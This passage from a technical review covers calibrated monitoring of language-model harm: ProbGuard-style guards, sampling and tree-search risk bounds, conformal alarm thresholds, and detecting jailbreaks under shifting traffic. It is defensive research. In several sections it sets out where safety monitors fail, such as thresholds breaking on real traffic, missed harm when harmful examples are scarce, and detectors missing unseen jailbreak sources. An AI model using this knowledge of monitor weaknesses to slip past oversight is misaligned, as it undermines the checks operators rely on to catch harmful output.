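However good the neural layer is, the model can carry information from the past into the future only through a single hidden state. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that this information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible states, which is 12 bits for 4,096 states. Identifying a token from GPT-2's vocabulary can take up to 15.6 bits, so the state cannot always record even which token came last. More states would raise the limit, but the computation per step grows with the square of their number unless the model has a special structure.

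The better predictions made little difference to toxicity. On GPT-2 Large, the share of prompts with a toxic output was 0.015, compared with 0.016 for TRACE with its decoding transformation. The average maximum toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.152, and generation took 1.14 times as long as without steering. Even this small gain may not come entirely from the neural layer, because Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained their model on continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, while TRACE's model learned from texts that GPT-2 wrote without a prompt. Toxic outputs were also already so rare that there was little room for improvement. These results do not measure calibration, which could have improved much more or not at all.

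*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits with Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to find the causes of the remaining gap. One cause is how a circuit produces its predictions. A hidden Markov model averages the token distributions of its states, so a token's probability cannot exceed the highest probability that any one state gives it. A Transformer computes logits and applies a softmax, which makes sharp predictions much easier.

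A hidden Markov model with this kind of output predicted text from the Penn Treebank, a small standard dataset, about as well as a two-layer Transformer. On a larger sample from Wikipedia, the change improved the model considerably, but it still did worse than the Transformer. TRACE's recursion no longer applies to the modified model, however. The recursion requires each state to have fixed probabilities for the next token, and in the modified model those probabilities depend on the whole set of state probabilities through a softmax.

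The other cause is that circuits combine information in a fixed pattern, while a Transformer can connect different parts of a text depending on the text's content. Zhao and colleagues tested this with artificial sequences. In some, each token was repeated immediately, and in others the second half copied the first. A circuit whose structure matched the repetition had a cross-entropy of about 3.15 per token, close to the Transformer's 3.02. A circuit with the wrong structure had a cross-entropy of about 6.3.

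Combining circuits with different structures should help in theory, and it did on a mixture of the artificial sequences, where it lowered the cross-entropy from 6.22 to 5.43. On the Penn Treebank, the cross-entropy stayed at 6.53. Real language mixes many kinds of connection, and no good way yet exists to train a circuit that captures them all.

These experiments used hidden Markov models with at most 128 states, so they do not measure the error in TRACE's much larger model. The toxicity tests used language models with at most about two billion parameters. The simpler models have narrowed the gap most for the next few tokens and least for the longer-range predictions that a monitor needs to warn of harm several sentences ahead.

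## ProbGuard and search-tree bounds: estimating a language model's own chance of harmful output

TRACE replaces the language model with a simpler one because no computer can add up the probabilities of every text the original might write. Monte Carlo estimation instead lets the original model finish a text many times and counts the harmful endings. The count varies by chance, but it comes from the model that people use.

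*ProbGuard*, which Huang, Yao and colleagues published in August 2026, uses such counts to train a fast guard. It is unrelated to the agent monitor of the same name. Other researchers use sampling, or a search through possible continuations, to bound a model's chance of harmful output.

### Training a guard on sampled endings

ProbGuard estimates how likely a response is to turn out unsafe when the model has written only its first k tokens:

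C = P(the judge calls the finished response unsafe | the prompt and the first k tokens)

To create training data, Huang and colleagues took 3,000 harmful prompts and had a language model write the first 5 to 15 tokens of an answer to each. The model then continued each opening 16 times, writing up to 512 tokens each time. CalibEval, a classifier they had trained as the judge, labelled each finished response safe or unsafe. The training target was the fraction labelled unsafe, so 4 unsafe responses out of 16 gave a target of 0.25.

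The guard is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B. In use, it reads the prompt and the monitored model's 50 most probable tokens at each step so far, without sampling any continuations. It weights each token's embedding by its probability. If the model wrote "I" but gave "Sure" a probability of 30%, the guard's input reflects both words. ProbGuard first converts the candidate tokens to text, so it can also monitor models with a different vocabulary.

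Training minimises the cross-entropy between the guard's prediction and the share of unsafe endings. Because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, random errors in individual targets slow learning but do not bias the predictions.

Four months earlier, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) had trained a guard called StreamGuard on nearly the same quantity in *Predict, Don't React*. StreamGuard also learns from 16 continuations of each partial response, four from each of four language models, but its only input is the text. It therefore predicts what might follow if a typical model continued the text, whereas ProbGuard tries to predict what the monitored model itself would do.

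### Where the better calibration comes from

The main test used three language models and prompts from three public datasets. When Qwen3-8B was monitored on prompts from the PKU dataset and had written ten tokens, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.0141 and an ECE of 0.0249. The best of the 13 other methods in this setting was the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, with a Brier score of 0.1151 and an ECE of 0.0979. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, ProbGuard's average Brier score was 79.6% lower than streaming Qwen3Guard's, and its average ECE was 71.9% lower.

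Huang and colleagues state that ProbGuard was the best calibrated in all nine settings. This is true of the Brier score, but in one setting an activation probe called ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE, 0.0942 against 0.0989. ProbGuard's average Brier score is still 70% lower than the average for the best rival in each setting, as judged by Brier score.

This large lead is less surprising given what the rivals were built to predict. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming guard that classifies each new token as safe, unsafe or controversial. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), by Li, Sheng and colleagues, presents another rival, trained on harm labels for whole responses and single tokens. A newer guard, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), gives the probability that the response so far is unsafe.

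These guards can judge the text so far correctly and still predict its ending badly. Kavumba and colleagues give the example of a response that has only announced instructions for building a bomb. A guard that looks for harmful content may call this response safe because it contains no instructions yet. ProbGuard's test would count that as an error if most continuations provided the instructions.

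The comparison with 13 other methods leaves out StreamGuard and would be fairer with it included. However, Huang and colleagues trained a version of their own guard that takes tokens as input instead of the probabilities of the 50 candidates. The table gives Brier scores on the PKU prompts.

| Monitored model | Streaming Qwen3Guard | ProbGuard trained on tokens | ProbGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1151 | 0.0159 | 0.0141 |
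| Llama3-8B | 0.1919 | 0.0286 | 0.0227 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.0101 | 0.0055 | 0.0043 |

The token version achieves most of the improvement, so the extra information in the probabilities is not the main reason for ProbGuard's lead. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma, the token version had the lower ECE. Both versions were trained on sampled endings, with prompts from the same datasets as the test and labels from the same judge. An operator who cannot see the monitored model's probabilities could probably get much of the benefit from text alone.

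### What sixteen samples can resolve

The Brier scores in this test compare each prediction with the share of unsafe endings among 16 samples, which can only be a multiple of 1/16, or 0.0625. If the true chance is q, this share has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/16), which is 0.125 at q = 0.5. For a prediction s, the expected score is

(s − q)² + q(1 − q)/16

Even a perfect prediction would therefore score 0.0156 at q = 0.5, worse than ProbGuard's average of 0.0141. ProbGuard's average can be lower because the noise is much smaller when q is close to 0 or 1.

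Huang and colleagues measured the noise by comparing shares from 16 samples with shares from 128. The root-mean-square difference was 0.0711, which squares to about 0.005, so noise in the targets accounts for roughly a third of ProbGuard's Brier score. The remaining 0.009 corresponds to a typical error of nearly ten percentage points. The same noise affects the rivals' scores, so it does not explain ProbGuard's lead.

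An error of ten percentage points matters little if the operator intervenes at 50%, but a great deal if a review is worthwhile at any risk above 0.2%, as in the earlier example (c = 1, L = 500). If the true risk were 1%, 85% of starting points would have no unsafe ending among 16 samples, so their targets would be the same as if the risk were zero.

In principle, a guard can learn small probabilities by averaging over many similar cases, but it needs enough harmful examples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that an event with probability μ appears about once in 1/μ ordinary samples. If each of 3,000 prompts had a risk of one in 10,000, 16 samples per prompt would produce about five harmful responses in total.

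Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, recommend judging such estimates by their ratio to the true probability, because errors at this level barely change the Brier score. One existing measure of this kind, the Itakura–Saito loss, is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, however rare the event. Its heavier penalty for underestimates suits monitors whose missed harms do more damage than unnecessary reviews. But an estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, so Parulekar and Liu propose a version that stays finite.

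### The judge and the missing harmless prompts

The targets also inherit the judge's errors. On responses from the PKU dataset, CalibEval caught 94.4% of those labelled unsafe and wrongly flagged 5.8% of those labelled safe. If these rates held everywhere, a true risk p would appear in the targets as

0.944p + 0.058(1 − p)

A guard that matched its targets perfectly would then overstate small risks, reporting a risk of 1% as 6.7% and a risk of zero as 5.8%. The judge probably makes fewer mistakes on plain refusals, which would reduce the overstatement, but the overall false-alarm rate does not show by how much.

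The dataset's labels are also open to dispute. GPT-5 flagged 41.4% of the responses that the dataset labels safe. Huang and colleagues treat these as GPT-5's errors, but use GPT-5 to decide whether jailbreak attacks succeeded. Their calibration and early-stopping results therefore use different standards of harm.

In the early-stopping test, ProbGuard could halt a response after ten tokens. Huang and colleagues ran six kinds of jailbreak attack on Qwen3-8B, each with 200 harmful prompts. Without a guard, 45.8% of the attacks succeeded. ProbGuard reduced this to 0.75% (9 of 1,200), compared with 2.42% (29) for Llama Guard 3, the best competing guard. A version of ProbGuard with only 0.6 billion parameters let through 2.83%.

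These results show that a few tokens can be enough to recognise a successful attack, but they do not measure how often ProbGuard would interrupt harmless answers. The test prompts were all harmful, as in R²-Guard's jailbreak tests, and so were the training prompts. Huang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for harmless prompts.

A false alarm on a harmful prompt does little damage, because the safe response it cuts off is usually a refusal. In ordinary use, a false alarm cuts off an answer that somebody needs, and most alarms may be false because harmful output is rare. An operator would have to test ProbGuard on ordinary requests before using it on them.

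Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on harmless responses chosen to resemble unsafe ones. Their largest model flagged 4.5% of these, compared with 4.6% for the streaming Qwen3Guard of the same size. On a separate set of 813 unsafe responses, it missed 4.9%, compared with 7.9% for Qwen3Guard. In these tests, predicting future harm reduced misses without raising more false alarms. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, where fewer responses look dangerous.

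ProbGuard's usefulness later in a response is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues tested it on at most the first 20 tokens, and its Brier score improved only from 0.0174 after five tokens to 0.0157 after 20. Most of the useful information seems to be in the prompt and the opening words. That may be enough to predict whether a model will refuse, but harmful content can also appear after a long harmless introduction.

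### Upper limits from repeated sampling

An evaluator can bound, at a chosen confidence level, the probability that a model responds harmfully to a particular prompt by sampling many responses and computing a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this method.

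The calculation is simplest when none of the samples is harmful. If the true probability of harm is p, the chance of getting n harmless responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 99% interval, the upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.5%, because a two-sided interval allows half of its 1% error on each side:

upper limit = 1 − 0.005^(1/n)

With 1,000 harmless responses, this gives a limit of 0.53%. An evaluator would need about 2,650 harmless responses to bring the limit below 0.2%, and about 530,000 to bring it below one in 100,000. Sixteen harmless responses are compatible with a risk of up to 20.6%, even at the lower confidence level of 95%.

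When some responses are harmful, the method also gives a lower limit. If x of n responses are harmful, the lower limit of a 99% interval is the value of p at which x or more harmful responses would occur with probability 0.5%. The upper limit is the value at which x or fewer would also occur with probability 0.5%. For example, 10 harmful responses in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18%.

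These limits do not depend on how the language model works, but they require independent samples and a sample size chosen in advance. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee covers the procedure rather than any single case. If an evaluator computed 99% intervals for 1,000 prompts, about ten might not contain the true probability.

Each interval covers one prompt under fixed settings. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model gave no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0, where unlikely tokens are more common. The wording of the prompt can matter even more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked another model to rephrase harmful requests without trying to get around safeguards. Some rephrasings changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

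Angell and colleagues also show why testing one response per prompt is not enough. They gave language models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable token. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0%. A model that refuses a request once may therefore still comply if many users ask the same thing.

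### Estimating rare harm with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They sample from a modified model that produces harmful responses more often, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. If a harmful response has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.01 under the modified one, it counts as 0.01 of a harmful response. The weighted average is still correct for the original model. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the Clopper–Pearson formula does not apply directly, because it assumes that every sample counts equally.

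*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the original model unchanged. The method pauses generation at intervals, makes more copies of partial responses that seem closer to harm, and gives each copy a smaller weight. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be correct on average over many runs.

The estimate from a single run can still easily be several times too low or too high. On one story-writing prompt, the reference probability of a toxic ending was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, one version of the method gave an average of 1.29 × 10⁻⁵, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.00 × 10⁻⁵. This version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision, while a version that was worse at identifying promising partial responses needed more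 than twice as many.

### A lower bound from a partly explored tree

Nazeri and colleagues also compute a lower bound with no sampling error. They represent everything a model might write as a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch adds a token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way.

Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sorry" with probability 0.95, "Sure" with probability 0.04, and something else with probability 0.01. A search follows the "Sure" branch and finds that half of its probability leads to text that the judge classifies as harmful. The total chance of a harmful answer is therefore at least 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%. Any harmful text in the branches not yet searched could only raise this total.

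The search favours branches that seem more likely to lead to harm. Poor choices make the bound lower than it could have been, but never wrong. A Clopper–Pearson interval, by contrast, has a small chance of missing the true value.

This certainty is relative to the judge, and it assumes that once the judge labels a partial response harmful, every possible continuation counts as harmful too. Otherwise, the search could not add the probability of the whole branch without examining it. A word list meets this condition because a forbidden word stays in the text whatever follows. A classifier that judges whole responses may not, since it could flag a quotation as harmful but no longer flag the response once a condemnation of the quotation follows.

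Most of the reported experiments used short word lists to judge whether a response was harmful. Word lists keep the mathematics simple, but they can count a response as harmful for naming a forbidden item in a warning. A guaranteed lower bound on the chance that a listed word appears is therefore not necessarily a lower bound on the chance of real harm.

The bounds were also very low. The table shows three experiments at a temperature of 1.0, in each of which every method could generate up to 1,000 tokens.

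| Model and request | Harmful share in samples | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, making an explosive | 0 | 0 to 0.052 | 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, robbing a bank | 0.086 | 0.024 to 0.207 | 4.18 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hacking Wi-Fi | 0.047 | 0.006 to 0.161 | 5.18 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first experiment, the tree search proved that harmful output was possible when sampling had found none. In the other two, harmful responses were common enough for sampling to find them. Sampling's lower limit on the probability of harm was at least millions of times higher than the tree search's, because the tree search had examined only a tiny part of what the model might write.

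The first result also shows that the two limits can be too far apart to guide a decision. They put the risk between 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.052. If review is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.002, an operator should review a case when the lower limit is above 0.002 and can pass it when the upper limit is below 0.002, but neither is true here. The search is more useful for finding examples of rare failures, which developers can use to retrain the model.

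### Exact sums on a truncated tree

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, make the tree small enough for a computer to examine in full. They keep at most the two most probable tokens at each step and stop after eight tokens, which leaves no more than 2⁸ = 256 endings. A language model judges whether each ending is harmful. They then add up the probabilities of the harmful endings and call the total bounded harm reachability.

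The sum is exact for this small tree. The method assigns all the probability it discards to a state labelled "unknown". If the harmful endings total 0.02 and the unknown state has 0.08, the full chance of an eight-token ending that the judge classifies as harmful is between 0.02 and 0.10. The reported figure is the lower bound, 0.02.

Kapoor and colleagues aim to keep 99% of the probability at each step. If two tokens are always enough for this, the tree keeps at least 0.99⁸, or 92%, of the total after eight tokens. But the tree keeps at most two tokens per step even when they cover much less. If they covered 80% at every step, only 17% of the total would remain. The method would also miss any harm that begins with the third most probable token.

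Stopping after eight tokens means the judge sees only the opening of a response. That opening may sound compliant without containing anything harmful, or it may be polite and lead to something dangerous, so the total is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the chance that a finished response will be harmful. The total also depends on the judge, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that a different version of the judge could change their results.

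Even so, the method detected differences between models that a single response would not show. On 100 harmful requests, four models gave no harmful responses when they always chose the most probable token, but their average reachability ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

To check the figures against finished responses, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 540 prompts per model and had another classifier judge them. Prompts with higher reachability tended to produce harmful responses more often. The rank correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Reachability is therefore informative about risk, but these correlations do not measure calibration.

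### Cost and live use

The following table compares the work that each method requires, assuming responses of up to 512 tokens when sampling.

| Method | Result | Work |
|---|---|---|
| *ProbGuard*, 8B version | Prediction without a guarantee | 36 seconds per 1,000 partial responses |
| 16 samples | Estimate with a standard error of up to 0.125 | Up to 8,192 tokens and 16 judgments per case |
| 1,000 samples with Clopper–Pearson | Interval with a chosen confidence level | Up to 512,000 tokens and 1,000 judgments per case |
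| Tree search by Nazeri and colleagues | Certain lower bound, relative to the judge | About an hour per experiment on an H100 processor, covering several settings |
| Truncated tree by Kapoor and colleagues | Exact total for the branches kept | Up to 255 next-token calculations and 256 judgments per case |

Only ProbGuard is clearly fast enough to check every response as the model writes it. It does the compute-intensive sampling once, during training, and then makes a single prediction per case. The truncated tree might be practical for a small number of suspicious prompts, since a computer can process all the branches at each depth in parallel. Nazeri and colleagues intend their bounds for testing models offline.

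The slower methods can help an operator decide how far to trust the fast one. The operator could randomly select cases from real traffic that ProbGuard rated low-risk, sample many continuations of each, and have people check some of the judge's labels. Even one continuation per case could be informative. If 1,000 cases scored below 0.002 and the scores were accurate, the expected number of harmful endings would be at most two, so finding ten would be strong evidence that the guard understates the risk. This check would take 1,000 continuations in total instead of 1,000 for every case.

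## Conformal alarm thresholds and what happens when traffic changes

An operator has to decide how high a monitor's score must be to raise an alarm, even when the score is not a probability of harm. Conformal prediction can set this threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms or on missed harm, if new cases are exchangeable with the old ones.

### A threshold from ranks

Suppose reviewers have confirmed that 999 cases are harmless, and the operator wants at most 1% of harmless cases to raise an alarm. The monitor scores all 999. When a new case arrives with score s, the operator counts how many of the n confirmed cases score at least as high and calculates the conformal p-value:

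p = (1 + number of harmless cases with a score of at least s) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most 0.01. With n = 999, this happens when at most nine of the confirmed harmless cases look as suspicious as the new one.

To prove this, suppose the new case is harmless too, and add it to the 999. By exchangeability, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one. At most ten of them can have nine or fewer others that score at least as high, because in any group of eleven, the lowest-scoring case has at least ten others that score at least as high. The new case raises an alarm only if nine or fewer others score at least as high, so the chance of an alarm is at most 10/1,000.

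This argument doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so it holds for a guard model, a probe or a log density. But the operator has to finalize the monitor before it scores the 999 cases, because a monitor that had learned from them would probably give them lower scores than new harmless cases.

The 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 cases that the operator might have collected. For one particular set, the true false-alarm rate usually lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% if no scores are tied. With n harmless cases, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), so a monitor with a 1% limit and fewer than 99 harmless cases would never raise an alarm.

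The guarantee describes how often harmless cases raise alarms, not the probability that a flagged case is harmful. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about phishing emails. The probability that a flagged email is phishing also depends on the base rate. When phishing is rare, most flagged emails can be legitimate even if each has a p-value of 0.01 or less.

### Phishing filters with only ten scores

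Bista and colleagues evaluated the method using 39,935 public emails. They calibrated the filters on 2,000 legitimate emails and tested them on 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted ones. Most of the unwanted emails were ordinary spam. Three language models scored the emails. The researchers trained BERT for the task and asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for a phishing probability. For comparison, they set an ordinary threshold on a separate validation set with the same target of 1% false alarms.

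| Model | Distinct scores | Caught, ordinary | False alarms, ordinary | Caught, conformal | False alarms, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

All three conformal thresholds stayed within the limit. Temperature scaling gave the same results as the ordinary threshold for every model, and isotonic regression did so for Claude and GPT-4o. Neither correction can separate emails with the same score.

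Ties are the probable reason that Claude's ordinary threshold produced 4.0% false alarms. With only 11 scores, the 99th percentile can fall on a score that many legitimate emails share, and an alarm at that score flags them all. The conformal formula counts ties against raising an alarm, which pushes the threshold up to the next score. An ordinary threshold that handled ties the same way would probably have worked about as well. Bad luck does not explain the false alarms, because a threshold with a true rate of 4% would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set, far more than the 17 that the target allows.

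Whether the conformal threshold leads to better decisions depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In a set of 10,000 emails, 200 of them unwanted, using the conformal threshold with Claude's scores would avoid about 314 false alarms but miss about 13 more unwanted emails, so it is the better choice unless a miss is worse than about 25 false alarms. With GPT-4o's scores, it would avoid about 137 false alarms but miss about 65 more unwanted emails, so the ordinary threshold is better if a miss is worse than about two false alarms. Bista and colleagues would not use GPT-4o's scores with a 1% limit either.

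Finer scores help more than a more sophisticated threshold. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o vary its answers and averaged three of them, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105. The conformal threshold then caught 73.2% of unwanted emails instead of 28.5%, with false alarms still at about 0.5%. Breaking ties at random raised the share caught by the original ten scores to 80.0%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random number, which would be hard to justify to somebody whose email the filter had blocked.

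An operator can also use several p-value cut-offs to choose between actions. In *ConformalGuard*, emails with a p-value above 0.10 pass, those between 0.01 and 0.10 go to an analyst, those between 0.005 and 0.01 go to a specialist, and the rest are blocked, though staff can reverse the block. If exchangeability holds, the filter blocks at most 0.5% of legitimate emails, but it may block or send for review up to 10% of them. For a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, that is up to 4,950 legitimate emails a day. The operator therefore has to consider the reviewers' time when choosing the cut-offs.

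### Alarms while a model is writing

A monitor that checks an output after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) handles this with a single threshold, λ. A separate model, the verifier, scores the output after each step, with higher scores for safer text. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below λ. A harmless output therefore causes a false alarm exactly when its lowest score is below λ, so the whole output can count as one case.

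They choose λ by conformal risk control, which extends the rank argument to other losses between 0 and 1. The loss must never decrease as the threshold moves in one direction. It could be the severity of an error, for example, or the cost of delegating a case to a stronger model. For false alarms, the method picks the highest λ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the calibration cases) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

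where ε is the limit. The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. If k of the n harmless outputs raise false alarms, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. With n = 999 and ε = 1%, k can be at most nine, as before.

This limits the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which keeps the rate below the limit for all but a small share of calibration sets. For 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%, an exact binomial calculation would allow only four false alarms among 999 harmless outputs. Scores then have to fall further before the monitor raises an alarm, so it catches less harm.

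Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with e-valuator, a method that models how the scores are distributed at each step and adds up the evidence in a sequential test. They used two language models' solutions to mathematics problems, where errors stood in for harm, and two sets of conversations with harmful content. Llama Guard scored the conversations in Anthropic's red-teaming data, where people had tried to provoke harmful answers. For the other set, FineHarm, they used a verifier trained on the same kind of data. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, gives approximate results for a false-alarm limit of 20%. The last two columns show how far through an output the alarm came, on average.

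| Data | Caught, single threshold | Caught, e-valuator | Alarm point, single threshold | Alarm point, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The single threshold did as well as the more complicated method except on the red-teaming data, where it missed far more harm. It raised alarms earlier there on average, but the average includes only the conversations that each monitor caught, so it may look faster partly because it caught mainly the obvious cases. The 20% false-alarm limit is much too loose for most services, since it lets the monitor interrupt one harmless output in five.

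The choice of verifier made a larger difference. On Mistral's mathematics solutions, with a limit of about 30%, a dedicated verifier caught over 90% of the errors, while the model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation, caught about half.

A single threshold also produces a higher false-alarm rate on long outputs than on short ones. If each harmless step had an independent 1% chance of scoring below λ, about 5% of five-step outputs would raise a false alarm, but 39% of fifty-step outputs would. The guarantee limits the average false-alarm rate over the mix of lengths in the calibration data. If users start having longer conversations, the rate can exceed that limit even though the verifier scores each step as accurately as before.

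### What it costs to limit missed harm

The same rule can limit missed harm if the calibration cases are all harmful. If a threshold misses k of n confirmed harmful cases, (k + 1)/(n + 1) must not exceed the limit. Even when k is zero, a limit of 0.1% requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.001, so the operator needs at least 999 harmful cases. With fewer, the operator can satisfy the guarantee only by blocking everything, however good the monitor is. Gao notes that statisticians had worked out minimum sample sizes for a related guarantee before anyone monitored language models.

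The table gives the smallest number of harmful cases needed for several limits on the miss rate, assuming the threshold misses none of those cases. The last column is for operators who want 95% confidence that the true miss rate is within the limit.

| Limit on missed harm | On average | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

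*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested 23 language models and guards as judges of instructions to AI agents, using 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones. Ray repeatedly split the instructions in half, using one half to set a threshold and the other to test it. With a limit of 5% on missed harm, every judge had to block everything. Even a perfect judge would have had to do so, because at that limit the rule requires at least 19 malicious examples to let anything through, and half of 35 is at most 18.

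With a limit of 10%, a judge could pass some instructions only if its threshold missed none of the malicious ones in the calibration half. In the other half, Gemma-2-9B then missed 1.0% of malicious instructions and blocked 78% of harmless ones, a rate at which few services could operate.

Larger samples do not remove this weakness if the limit shrinks too. With exactly 999 harmful cases and a limit of 0.1%, the lowest-scoring harmful case sets the threshold. If a reviewer has labelled one harmless recipe as harmful, the monitor may have to block nearly everything that scores higher than that recipe. With 9,999 cases and the same limit, an operator could set a threshold that misses nine of them, so a few wrong labels would affect it less.

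Harmful cases are also hard to collect. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to label about a million random requests to find 999 harmful ones. Using published collections of attacks is quicker, but the guarantee then covers only attacks like those in the collections.

Monitoring agents that take many actions requires still more data. Ray's simplest certificate divides the allowed chance of a missed violation by the number of steps. To keep that chance below 1% over 50 steps, the monitor may miss only 0.02% of violations at each step, which requires 4,999 harmful examples. Ray also gives a version that treats each complete task as one case, for which 99 tasks are enough. However, this version limits the share of all tasks that contain a missed violation, so if only one task in 1,000 contains any violation, a monitor that lets everything pass meets a limit of 1%.

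### Thresholds that fail on real traffic

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which developers often violate from the start by calibrating on tidy data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals and one that looks for unusual text, running each with four language models. They used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate, then applied those thresholds to harmless prompts from real chatbot users.

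For a detector called MTK, the false-alarm rate on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. Of the 20 combinations of detector and language model, 19 had rates above 5%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the rate up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts worked better on another such collection, though not perfectly.

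Recalibrating on real prompts brought MTK's false alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detector then caught fewer attacks. With Llama-2, its average detection rate over twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The earlier rate was high partly because the detector was also flagging many harmless prompts.

A fixed limit on false alarms can also make a monitor miss many attacks that it would catch if slightly more false alarms were allowed. For one kind of attack on Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Many operators would accept the extra 2.2 percentage points of false alarms to catch every prompt, but they would find this option only if they looked at each kind of attack separately.

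There is a theoretical limit on how much a change in harmless traffic can raise the false-alarm rate. Let ε be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A threshold with a limit of α then raises false alarms on at most α + ε of the new cases. In the phishing study, a simple classifier could identify an email's source with 97.7% accuracy, which suggests that the sources hardly overlap and that ε is close to 1. The bound would then allow almost any false-alarm rate. But when Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on one source of legitimate emails and tested it on another, the false-alarm rate was only 2.1% instead of 1%, evidently because the emails' scores differed much less than their texts.

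### Watching for change without labels

An operator can look for changes in the scores themselves. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a detector that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and raises an alarm if the gap is unusually wide. In 800 tests with four safety classifiers, the prompts switched from harmless to mostly harmful, with five kinds of change in their wording or form.

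In 86.8% of the tests, the detector raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream without a switch. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the switch. The detector never missed a switch, and the other tests failed because of false alarms.

However, a sudden switch to mostly harmful prompts is easy to notice. In one simulation, the detector caught the change in 80% of streams only when the new kind of prompt made up at least 20% of the traffic. If attacks on a service rose from one request in 1,000 to one in 100, they would still be far below that level. The detector also reacts to innocent changes. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the detector on similar traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%.

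Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for a more specific change, the arrival of a new attack method. They calculate a separate p-value for each known method, which measures how well that method explains a prompt's internal representation. Their detector combines the evidence from the last ten prompts and raises an alarm after three consecutive checks in which no single known method explains them. It detected 45.8% of unseen sources. A version that uses the whole history detected 64.8%, but old evidence can affect it long after an attacker has changed methods.

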